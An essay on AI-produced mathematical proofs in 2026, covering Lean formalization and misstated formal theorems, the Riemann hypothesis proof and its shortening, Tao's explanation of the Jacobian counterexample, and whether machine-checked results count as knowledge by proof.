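None of the software can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem that amounts to this:

```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x ^ k + y ^ k ≠ z ^ k
```

The statement looks right and compiles, but it is false because ℕ includes 0 in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It should require x, y and z to be positive.

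This mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the theorem, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which states that beyond every number n there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime :=
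  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The arrow after `p > n` should be ∧, the symbol for "and". With the arrow, the theorem requires only a number p that forms a twin pair *if* it is greater than n. The number 0 is never greater than n, so it always qualifies. The one-line proof is valid, depends on no suspicious axiom, and would pass every checker in the table above. Only a person who reads the statement, or a model asked to read it, could notice that it proves nothing about twin primes.

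The statement that Alpöge proved has been in Mathlib since before his project began:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean can be read almost word for word: for every complex number s other than 1 and −2, −4, −6 and so on, if the zeta function is zero at s, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib has to assign the zeta function a value at 1, where it really has none. Excluding 1 ensures that this arbitrary value cannot affect whether the statement is true.

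A reader also has to check the definition of `riemannZeta` and the definitions it uses. Besides the experts' reading, there is good evidence that these are correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the work behind the statement. In the same project, they proved Dirichlet's theorem that sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, … contain infinitely many primes. A serious error in the definitions would probably have stopped them from proving classical theorems like that one. They also wrote the statement more than a year before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

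Other statements are much harder to read. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib. He also discusses Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

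This argument sounds circular, but it has some merit. If an error in the definitions had removed one of the real groups from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. However, if an error had added something that doesn't belong on the list, it would still be true that every finite simple group is on it. Whether a proof would expose the error depends on exactly what the theorem claims, so someone still has to read its statement.

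Terence Tao helps run Palomar, a new registry of Lean proofs. In his announcement, *Palomar* (Tao, 2026), he writes that a reader has to confirm that the proofs pass Lean's kernel, that nobody has slipped in extra axioms, and that the formal statements match the informal ones. Software can check the first two. Palomar opened for submissions in August because many mathematicians who want to rely on a Lean proof don't know enough Lean to check any of the three.

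### OpenAI's 722 papers

A proof in ordinary prose has the opposite problem, because the statement is easy to read but somebody has to go through the argument. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, more than anyone could read through. Buzzard writes that around 45% came with Lean code, but elsewhere in the same post he gives the number as 290, which is 40%.

For about 38 of the 290 papers that come with code, the code does not even state the main theorem. For example, Paper 194 announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, but it does not prove the conjecture, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before finishing some of the formalizations. If his figure of 290 is right, at most about 250 of the 722 papers,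 or 35%, came with a formal proof of their main theorem.

Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. That is less than 1% of the papers without code, but the share with errors could be higher, because papers are retracted only after someone finds the error. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but said he did not understand any of them. By mid-November nobody had systematically examined the remaining questions, such as whether each formal statement matches its paper, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. For most of these results, "checked in Lean" therefore meant that a check was possible and would probably succeed.

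A proof written by a person can't be trusted unread either. Shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, written entirely without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents formalized it in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Some of the 293 may be misprints, but that step invalidates the proof, since a proof cannot assume what it sets out to prove. A human referee might have taken months to find the step, and the author might have disputed the finding for months more.

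### Formalization becomes routine

A project like that would have been out of the question a year earlier. Even in March 2026, by Klowden and Tao's estimate, formalizing a proof was still far more work than writing it. Hales lists what has happened since models took over most of the work:

| Date | What was formalized | How |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | The prime number theorem | By Math Inc., with people stepping in whenever the AI got stuck |
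| January 2026 | Much of a topology textbook | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | The densest packing of balls in 24 dimensions | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
| May 2026 | Large parts of 26 textbooks | By a group at Meta |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | By Anthropic, 13 million lines in 11 days |

The people who formalized the Kepler conjecture by hand averaged about 25,000 lines per work year, while Anthropic's system wrote more than a million lines a day. The comparison overstates the system's output because its code is longer than necessary, as the later cuts to the 24-dimensional proof suggest. But checking the code is now clearly the bottleneck. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory compiling it. He told the company that he could not vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile,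 and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Individual mathematicians can now formalize their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses Lean to improve his research and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Buzzard, introducing the post, says he would probably not have believed it in 2024. Authors who do this are also well placed to catch a misstated theorem because they know what they meant to prove, whereas someone who downloads 13 million lines from a company has to work that out from the code.

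### Proof or testimony?

Suppose a number theorist has run every check in this section and says she knows the Riemann hypothesis is true. People normally know a theorem because they have followed a proof or trust someone who has. It isn't obvious which applies to her.

The best argument for calling it testimony is that her reasons for believing the theorem are all facts about software and people. If you challenged her, she could say that several programs accepted a file, that competent people wrote the programs, and that others got the same result on their own machines, but she could not explain why the zeros lie where they do. She could also turn out to be wrong about any of those facts. By contrast, once you have understood the picture of nested squares that proves the theorem about odd numbers, no discovery about a computer could give you a reason to doubt it. Her position may even be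 weaker than ordinary testimony. A chain of testimony about a theorem normally leads back to a person who followed the proof, and here there is no such person, so she is more like someone reading a thermometer.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and deny that Alpöge's code is a proof. They require a proof to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. I think the insight requirement is too strong. Multiplying out the formula for sums of two squares gives a reader almost no insight, as Avigad's example showed, but mathematicians would still call it a proof. Requiring that people can understand a proof is more plausible. But code that is too long for anyone to understand today might be understandable in ten years, and it would be odd if it became a proof then without having changed.

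The counterargument is that mathematicians have always relied on more than they can see at once. Someone on page 190 of a long paper is trusting her memory of page 10, as well as dozens of cited theorems whose proofs she has never read, some of which rest on others. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that published proofs are often incomplete and full of unstated assumptions. If all this counts as testimony, researchers know very few theorems by proof, perhaps not even their own. If it doesn't, it is hard to say why relying on a kernel should. A kernel checks a proof step by step, as a careful reader tries to do, and makes fewer mistakes. The theorem follows from the axioms by pure deduction, so the result isn't merely probable, as the result of a survey or an experiment is. The only doubt is whether the check was carried out properly, which applies to human readers too.

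But the reader on page 190 did once understand page 10, and she can usually say which lemma the proof most depends on and what would go wrong without it. Nobody can yet do that for most of the 17 million lines. So I think nobody knows the Riemann hypothesis by proof in the way that a student knows the theorem about odd numbers, and for now everybody believes it because of evidence about programs.

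This is no reason to be less confident in the theorem. People tend to trust testimony less than proof because witnesses make mistakes, but the programs that checked this proof are more reliable than most readers. A mathematician who believes a theorem because it appeared in a good journal is relying on one or two referees who may have skimmed the hardest part. Hales, who spent over a decade getting past that problem, writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. For those purposes, the Lean proof is as good as any other. Thurston wanted a proof to give him understanding, and would have found little of it here. Alpöge seems to want understanding too. He has said he intends to study the argument, simplify it and write it up properly. Until he does, his own confidence in the theorem rests on the same programs as everyone else's.

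## How does a long machine proof become short and readable?

Alpöge predicted that his proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be "massively simplified, likely immediately" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had replaced its 17 million lines of Lean with about 76,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the new version takes an hour or two on an ordinary one. But the new version still has almost 800 files of code, and whether the argument is easier to follow depends on what was shortened.

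### Pages, lines and ideas

A proof's length can be measured in pages of prose or lines of formal code. Specialists call the ratio between the two the de Bruijn factor, and it varies a great deal. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Lean proof of one Olympiad problem, written by the AI system Seed-Prover, that ran to 4,357 lines and had 16 times as many characters as the prose version. Some of the extra length is unavoidable because Lean needs details that a human reader would fill in, and the rest is clutter.

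The ratio of pages to lines of code is too unstable to reliably predict how long a readable proof will be. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, Jay (2026) used Alpöge's original figure of 250,000 pages for about 14.7 million lines of code to estimate that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages. With the corrected figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. The first complete prose version, which has since appeared, is about 700 pages long.

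None of these numbers measures how many new ideas a proof contains, which is often what makes it hard to read. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests measuring a proof's size relative to a shared library, so that concepts already in the library add nothing to the size. Letovsky is not a mathematician, but wrote a thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program. The measure works well for Lean, where the shared library is Mathlib. For people, a concept adds nothing only if the reader already knows it, so the same proof can be short for one mathematician and very long for another. For example, the second proof about sums of two squares is quick only for readers who already know the Gaussian integers.

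### Why lemmas make proofs shorter

Suppose that a statement P holds for the number 0, and that whenever it holds for a number k it also holds for k + 1. We want to prove P(1024) using only this rule, without induction. Going from P(0) to P(1), then to P(2) and so on takes 1,024 steps. Or we can prove ten lemmas first:

| Lemma | For every k, P(k) implies | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(k + 2) | Use the rule twice |
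| 2 | P(k + 4) | Use lemma 1 twice |
| 3 | P(k + 8) | Use lemma 2 twice |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | P(k + 1024) | Use lemma 9 twice |

The ten lemmas take 20 steps, and applying lemma 10 to P(0) makes 21. Each further lemma doubles the distance, so about 2,000 steps would reach 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits.

Proving each lemma for every k is what shortens the proof. A lemma stating only that P(0) implies P(2) would not help in getting from P(2) to P(4). Replacing every use of a lemma with its proof would turn the 21 steps back into 1,024. In the 1970s, logicians found theorems whose proofs grow by far more than this when the lemmas are removed.

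Induction is better still because it proves P(n) for every n at once. But it is a new principle, which the reader has to understand before the proof seems short. The 1,024-step proof is the longest of the three, but it takes the least thought to follow.

A proof without good lemmas repeats arguments. Letovsky points out that an AI can make a proof longer and harder to follow by not introducing definitions that would let it state a repeated argument once. This is a reasonable worry, because Jenne and colleagues found that models rarely introduce their own definitions.

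### Can a computer find the shortest proof?

In principle, a computer can find the shortest proof of any theorem that has already been proved. It could try every possible text in order of length until Lean accepts one, and it would succeed by the time it reached the length of the known proof. But with 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters, which is far too many to search. A method that quickly found a short proof whenever one exists would also show that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. P = NP means roughly that any answer that is quick to check is also quick to find.

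A search for a statement's shortest proof might never end if nobody has proved the statement. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. So no general method can take any statement and either return its shortest proof or report that there isn't one.

Some fairly short statements have only extraordinarily long proofs. If a program could always calculate, from a statement alone, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could check every text up to that limit and decide whether the statement has a proof. Church and Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement. Programs that shorten proofs therefore look for improvements, with no general way to calculate how much shorter a proof could be.

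### Letting a program do the editing

Such a program deletes steps that nothing else uses, turns repeated arguments into lemmas, and replaces stretches of reasoning with theorems from Mathlib or built-in commands. Here is a needlessly long Lean proof that a + b + c = c + b + a:

```
theorem swap_ends (a b c : ℕ) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  have h1 : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
  have h2 : b + c = c + b := Nat.add_comm b c
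  rw [h1, Nat.add_comm (b + a) c, ← Nat.add_assoc]
```

Nothing uses `h2`, so the program can delete that line. It can also replace the whole proof with `omega`, a command that handles simple arithmetic:

```
theorem swap_ends (a b c : ℕ) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  omega
```

Lean checks every attempt. If the program deletes `h1` instead, the last line fails and the program goes back to the version that worked. A bad edit wastes some computing time but can't produce a false theorem, as long as the program doesn't change the theorem's statement.

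The new proof is shorter but less informative. The long version shows which numbers change places, while a reader learns from `omega` only that the computer could prove the result. The shorter proof may not save Lean any work either, because `omega` still has to generate an explicit proof for the kernel to check.

Gu and colleagues trained a small model, ProofOptimizer, to shorten proofs without human examples. They had the model suggest four shorter versions of each of 145,000 machine-written proofs, used Lean to discard the invalid ones, and trained the model on the shortest of the rest. When they shorten a new proof, a separate program first removes commands that do nothing. The model then generates many candidates, and the shortest valid one becomes the starting point for the next round.

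Gu and colleagues measured length in tokens, which are roughly the words and symbols of the Lean code:

| Proofs | Average length before | After | Average cut per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 194 from miniF2F, mostly school competitions | 334 | 75 | 88% |
| 75 from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates | 1,468 | 811 | 57% |
| 4 from the 2025 Olympiad | 22,665 | 11,737 | 50% |

The last column makes the results look a little better than they are, because long proofs were harder to shorten. The total amount of code fell by 78% in the first group and 45% in the second.

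The study tested the shorter proofs' length, running time and usefulness as training data, but not whether people found them easier to read. Some probably are not easier, because the model replaced a quick argument with a brute-force check of cases, the sort of proof people complained about after the four-colour theorem. Such a check takes less code, but it made a few proofs much slower, although two-thirds of the Putnam proofs ran more than 10% faster after editing.

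ProofOptimizer dates from October 2025, and newer models can do much more than edit, as work on the Riemann proof showed. According to Jay, volunteers removed everything that the five final theorems did not use, but this saved at most about 8%, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. Only 6.6% of the archive was the final argument. Most of the rest built tools that the argument needed, including much established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. There was little to delete, so a much shorter proof had to establish the same results in a different way. Sernau's team and Claude rewrote the whole proof.

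They published the result in two editions. The compact one has the 76,000 lines of code. For the edition meant for people to read, the people who knew this code best used about four times as much of it, about 300,000 lines, or 477,000 with comments and blank lines.

### What Tao did with the Jacobian counterexample

A short machine result can also need digesting. A *polynomial map* in three dimensions takes three numbers and returns three others, each calculated from the inputs by a polynomial. Its *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches volume near a given point. If it isn't zero there, the map sends nearby points to different places. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This would mean that no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

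On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to (p, q, r), where

```
p = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
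r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can check these values with a page of algebra. The two-dimensional case is still open.

The next day Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. He writes that the formula looks like a massive miracle. Its determinant could have contained terms up to degree 18, so 1,329 coefficients had to be zero. (Tao's post says 1,299, a small slip.) Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total that can be adjusted. A geometric explanation already existed, and Tao rewrote it as an exercise for himself, using little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible.

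He split the problem into three parts. He wanted a map that sends nearby points to different places but some distant points to the same place, on a space that is ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. The map he used is multiplication. Take two polynomials, L = at + b and Q = ct² + dt + e, and multiply them:

LQ = ac t³ + (ad + bc) t² + (ae + bd) t + be

(Tao writes them with two variables, which is equivalent.) Distant pairs with the same product are easy to find, because a typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can be L while the product of the other two is Q.

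Unfortunately some nearby pairs have the same product too, since you can multiply L by 1.001 and divide Q by 1.001. Tao prevents this by requiring that

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The left-hand side is the *resultant* of L and Q. Multiplying L by a number and dividing Q by it multiplies the resultant by that number, so only one of the rescaled pairs meets the requirement. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q share a root, which never happens here. A small change to the coefficients therefore leaves it clear which root belongs to L, so nearby pairs have different products.

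Five coefficients and one equation leave four dimensions. To get down to three, Tao keeps only the products in which the coefficient of t² is 1, so that ad + bc = 1. If a is not 0, then a, b and c can be anything, and the two equations determine d and e. If a is 0, the equations become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b and c to be 1 and leave d and e free. So there is a two-dimensional slice for every value of a. The slices join up smoothly if we write

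b = 1 + ay and c = 1 − (3/2)ay + a²z

With this choice, the divisions by *a* all cancel, and *d* and *e* become polynomials in *a*, *y* and *z*. Since *a*, *y* and *z can take any values, the space is ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing the product *LQ* in terms of them gives the map Alpöge announced, apart from a trivial change of variables.

The constant determinant is no longer a miracle. Nearby points always go to different places, so the determinant is never 0, and over the complex numbers a polynomial that is never 0 must be constant. Nobody has to check 1,329 cancellations. The three colliding points make sense too, once Tao's formulas turn them back into polynomials:

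| Point | L | Q | LQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | 1 | t² − 1/4 | t² − 1/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | t − 1/2 | t + 1/2 | t² − 1/4 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −t − 1/2 | −t + 1/2 | t² − 1/4 |

They are three ways to factor the same polynomial.

Tao's version also passes Avigad's test, because it lets readers do something they could not do before. The announced formula comes with one collision, and with Tao's version readers can make more by choosing another cubic. For example, t³ + t² − 2t = t(t − 1)(t + 2) gives three points, (−1/2, 2, 36), (1/3, −4, 0) and (1/6, −4, −288), which the map sends to (0, −4, 2).

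One coincidence is still not fully explained. There are essentially three ways to make the final cut from four dimensions to three, and only one of them gives ordinary space. Tao checks that it works but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. His post is far longer than the counterexample, but it leaves fewer coincidences unexplained.

Weinreich (2026) argues in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that mathematicians should reject AI altogether, and objects that Tao's digestion of the proof was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. Tao discloses only that he used a chatbot to discuss aspects of the problem and to confirm several of the calculations. That leaves open which ideas were his, but it doesn't support Weinreich's description.

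### Replacing the machine's argument

Sometimes an expert finds a better proof instead of explaining the machine's. In August 2026 an internal version of Claude proved that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are simple (not repeated) and have real part 1/2. Alpöge and Ralph Furman verified the result. Three weeks later Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine announced a talk in Bonn, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. The announcement describes Claude's argument as technically intricate and its main mechanism as "not transparent", and promises a shorter and conceptually simpler proof.

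Lamzouri is judging his own work here, but the new proof did come very soon after the old one. Others also kept working on the problem. The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include an October preprint by Knausgård that raises the proportion from 67.25% to 67.35%. The Riemann hypothesis has since made half of the theorem redundant, because it puts all the nontrivial zeros on the line, but it does not imply that they are simple.

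### Reading the Riemann proof

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to Alpöge's proof the day after its release, and a 265-page version the day after that, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide covers only the zeta function and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

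Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and puts the difficulty in the same place. First, number theory gives an upper bound on how far certain sums over primes can rise above their expected values. Then well-understood analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would break this bound, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. Naskręcki checked the analysis separately in Lean, with the bound as an explicit assumption.

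*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation of the hypothesis, but it too leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. So the short accounts mostly shorten the part that was already easier to understand.

In *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Baiying Liu follows the readable edition of the shortened Lean proof, but writes out the whole argument in prose and cites only ordinary mathematical literature. The paper is about 700 pages long. Most of it covers the hard part, and the final step from the bound to the zeros takes about seven pages.

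Liu's introduction makes the main idea visible. It estimates, from below and from above, the volume spanned by a collection of highly symmetric functions. In the simplest case, and with many details left out, the logarithm of this volume (per dimension) satisfies

A − 3L − 2I ≤ log volume ≤ A − mR + L

Here R measures how far a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value, and m is the number of theta lifts in the chain. A is a large quantity that appears in both estimates, while L and I are errors. The lower estimate can't be greater than the upper one, so A cancels and

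mR ≤ 4L + 2I

If the chain is long and the errors are small, R has to be small. Most of the 700 pages go into proving the two estimates with small enough errors.

This also explains why Alpöge's announcement singled out one of Claude's suggestions as enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Claude suggested using a chain of about √x lifts for a sum over primes up to x. Dividing the inequality by m, which is about √x, gives the square-root accuracy that the Riemann hypothesis requires. The chain serves the same purpose as the repeated zero in Stepanov's method.

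Liu used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for help with drafting, reasoning and auditing, and thanks a reader for pointing out an error. The 700-page paper is new and may well contain other errors, but these would affect only the explanation, because Lean has checked the theorem separately. On 29 November, the same day as Axiom, Liu also released a proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis for two broad classes of number fields, using a substantially different route. Extending an argument is usually better evidence of understanding than summarising it, but the models helped so much that it is hard to say how much of the understanding was human.

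Most number theorists have had much less time with the proof. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, noted in November that people had not yet accepted this one by reading and absorbing the argument. Many number theorists want to understand it. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that on 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

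## What is it worth to know that a result is true before anyone can explain why?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes an 1859 passage in which Riemann called his hypothesis very probable. Riemann had set aside the search for a proof after a few brief attempts because he could do without one for the moment. Number theorists followed his example and spent more than a century working out what would be true if he was right. Since Alpöge released his proof in November, they have known that the hypothesis is true, which is enough for some purposes even though almost none of them can say why it is true.

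### Theorems that were waiting for a proof

Once somebody proves the conjecture that a conditional theorem assumes, the theorem holds outright, and nobody has to understand the proof to use it. But mathematicians do have to check that the new proof covers the version of the conjecture that their theorem assumed:

| Conditional theorem | What it assumes | Proved by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
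| Schoenfeld, 1976: an exact limit on the gap between the number of primes and the expected count | The Riemann hypothesis | Yes |
| Miller, 1976: a fast test for primes that never errs | The same for Dirichlet L-functions | Yes |
| Hooley, 1967: Artin's conjecture on primitive roots | The same for certain number fields | Apparently not |
| Khot, Kindler, Mossel and O'Donnell, 2007: a limit on approximating Max-Cut | The Unique Games Conjecture | Yes |
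| Khot and Regev, 2008: a limit on approximating Vertex Cover | The Unique Games Conjecture | Yes |

The Riemann hypothesis implies that the gap stays below some fixed multiple of √x log x. Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the multiple can be 1/(8π), or about 0.04, for every x from 2,657 upward. At x = 1 trillion this gives a limit of about 1.1 million, and the true gap is 38,263. Under the hypothesis, the same formula also holds for numbers far too large for any computer to count the primes below them.

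Gary Miller's test looks for a number that shows n is composite. For n = 341, the test can start with 2. Since 340 is 4 × 85, it raises 2 to the power 85 and divides by 341, which leaves a remainder of 32. Squaring 32 gives 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 1. If 341 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 340, so 341 is composite (it is 11 × 31). Miller showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite n has a small number that shows it is composite, and Eric Bach later showed that trying the numbers up to 2(log n)² is enough. For a 100-digit n, that means at most about 106,000 numbers.

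Miller called his assumption the *extended* Riemann hypothesis, so a reader could easily conclude that it is still open. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Riemann hypothesis, generalized* also uses "extended" for the version about Dirichlet L-functions, but others, including Cook's *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reserve it for number fields. Miller needed only the Dirichlet version, which Alpöge's library proves. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself, so anyone relying on Miller's test depends on other people's checks of the remaining four theorems. Rubinstein ran such checks and explains why the four statements mean what they should.

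The practical gain is small. Since 2002, computer scientists have had a fast primality test that is always correct and relies on no unproved assumption, though it is slower than Miller's. Programmers use a random version of Miller's test. Each trial detects a composite number with probability at least 3/4, so the chance that 20 trials all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

Christopher Hooley's theorem concerns repeating decimals, among other things. The decimal for 1/7 repeats after six digits, 142857, which is the longest that division by 7 allows. The decimal for 1/13 also repeats after six digits, but division by 13 allows up to twelve. Emil Artin conjectured in 1927 that infinitely many primes reach the maximum, and his conjecture puts their share at about 37% of all primes. Hooley proved this assuming that the Riemann hypothesis holds for the number fields made by adding all the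 kth roots of 10 to the rational numbers, for various k.

*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) covers two classes of fields, again assuming three published theorems. *Totally real* fields contain only real numbers, however you embed them in the complex numbers. A *CM field* has no real embedding and is twice the size of a totally real field inside it. Hooley's fields belong to neither class once k is 3 or more. For example, the field built from all the cube roots of 10 is not a CM field, because each of its three subfields of half its size is built from a single cube root of 10 and none is totally real.

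Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, used Axiom's software to prove a weaker result for every field, namely that no zero has a real part above 1 − 1/6000. Axiom's paper already uses an improved bound of 31/32. Hooley's argument needs more than this, but Thorner adapted the strategy from recent work on Artin's conjecture, so proving the conjecture may not require the full hypothesis.

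### What the Unique Games proof settled

In a unique game, each point of a network gets one of k labels, and each link between two points has a rule. Once you label one end of a link, only one label at the other end satisfies the rule. Suppose points A, B and C form a triangle, the labels run from 0 to 4 and then start again at 0, and the rules are B = A + 1, C = B + 1 and A = C + 1. Going round the triangle adds 3 to the label you started with, so no labelling satisfies all three rules, though many satisfy two.

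If some labelling satisfies every rule, you can find it by trying each label for one point and following the links. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few rules have to fail. For any small percentage, such as 1%, he conjectured that with enough labels it is *NP-hard* to distinguish networks in which some labelling satisfies 99% of the rules from networks in which no labelling satisfies more than 1%. This means that a fast method for distinguishing them would show that P = NP.

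The conjecture became famous for its implications about approximation. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast algorithm that guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. Other results showed that guaranteeing more than 94.1% is NP-hard, but left the range between the two figures open. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than Goemans and Williamson's does unless P = NP.

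In Vertex Cover, you choose as few points as possible so that every edge has a chosen point on at least one end. A simple method is to pick any edge, choose both its ends, delete every edge that touches them, and repeat until no edges are left. Any cover must include at least one end of each edge you picked, so yours is at most twice the minimum size. Researchers had looked for a fast algorithm that guarantees 1.9 or 1.5 times the minimum but hadn't found one, and they had proved only that guaranteeing a factor below about 1.41 is NP-hard. The conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed factor below 2, again unless P = NP.

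On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked toward a proof for years, texted him that it felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". Algorithm designers could still act on the result immediately. Someone hoping to guarantee 90% in Max-Cut could stop, or turn to restricted kinds of graph where the limit might not apply. Moshkovitz also noticed that the release includes direct hardness proofs for Max-Cut and related problems, so the limit for Max-Cut no longer depends on the conjecture.

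### How surprising is the answer?

In information theory, how much you learn from an answer depends on how likely you thought it was. If you gave a statement a probability of p, learning that it is true gives you log₂(1/p) *bits* of information, so learning the result of a fair coin toss gives you one bit.

| Experts' confidence in the conjecture | Bits if true | Bits if false | Expected bits |
|---|---|---|---|
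| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The last column shows the expected information, with each outcome weighted by its probability. At 95%, a refutation provides almost 60 times as much information as a proof, but it is so unlikely that the expected value is only 0.29 bits.

Hardly anyone polls experts before a proof appears, so placing real conjectures in this table is guesswork. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted L = BPL, which says that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. OpenAI's October proof of it therefore belongs near the bottom. The Riemann hypothesis probably does too. Many of Moshkovitz's colleagues had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, so its proof was worth closer to one bit.

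Matrix multiplication was a bigger surprise. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps, and the best possible exponent is called ω. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that ω = 2. In November OpenAI proved that ω is 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 rather than 4. A colleague who had been 95% sure that ω = 2 gained 4.3 bits of information from the proof. Aaronson had always been sceptical, so he learned less from it. Theorems that assume ω = 2 are still valid, but they are now useless because the assumption is false.

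A proof of something that almost everyone believes can be worth more than its bits suggest, because bits measure surprise and leave out how much depends on the answer. Suppose that 300 theorems assume a conjecture that experts think is 95% likely to be true. A proof would give those experts only 0.07 bits, and the figure would be the same if only three theorems assumed it, because they all depend on the same conjecture. But the proof would also remove the 5% chance that all 300 theorems lose their support at once.

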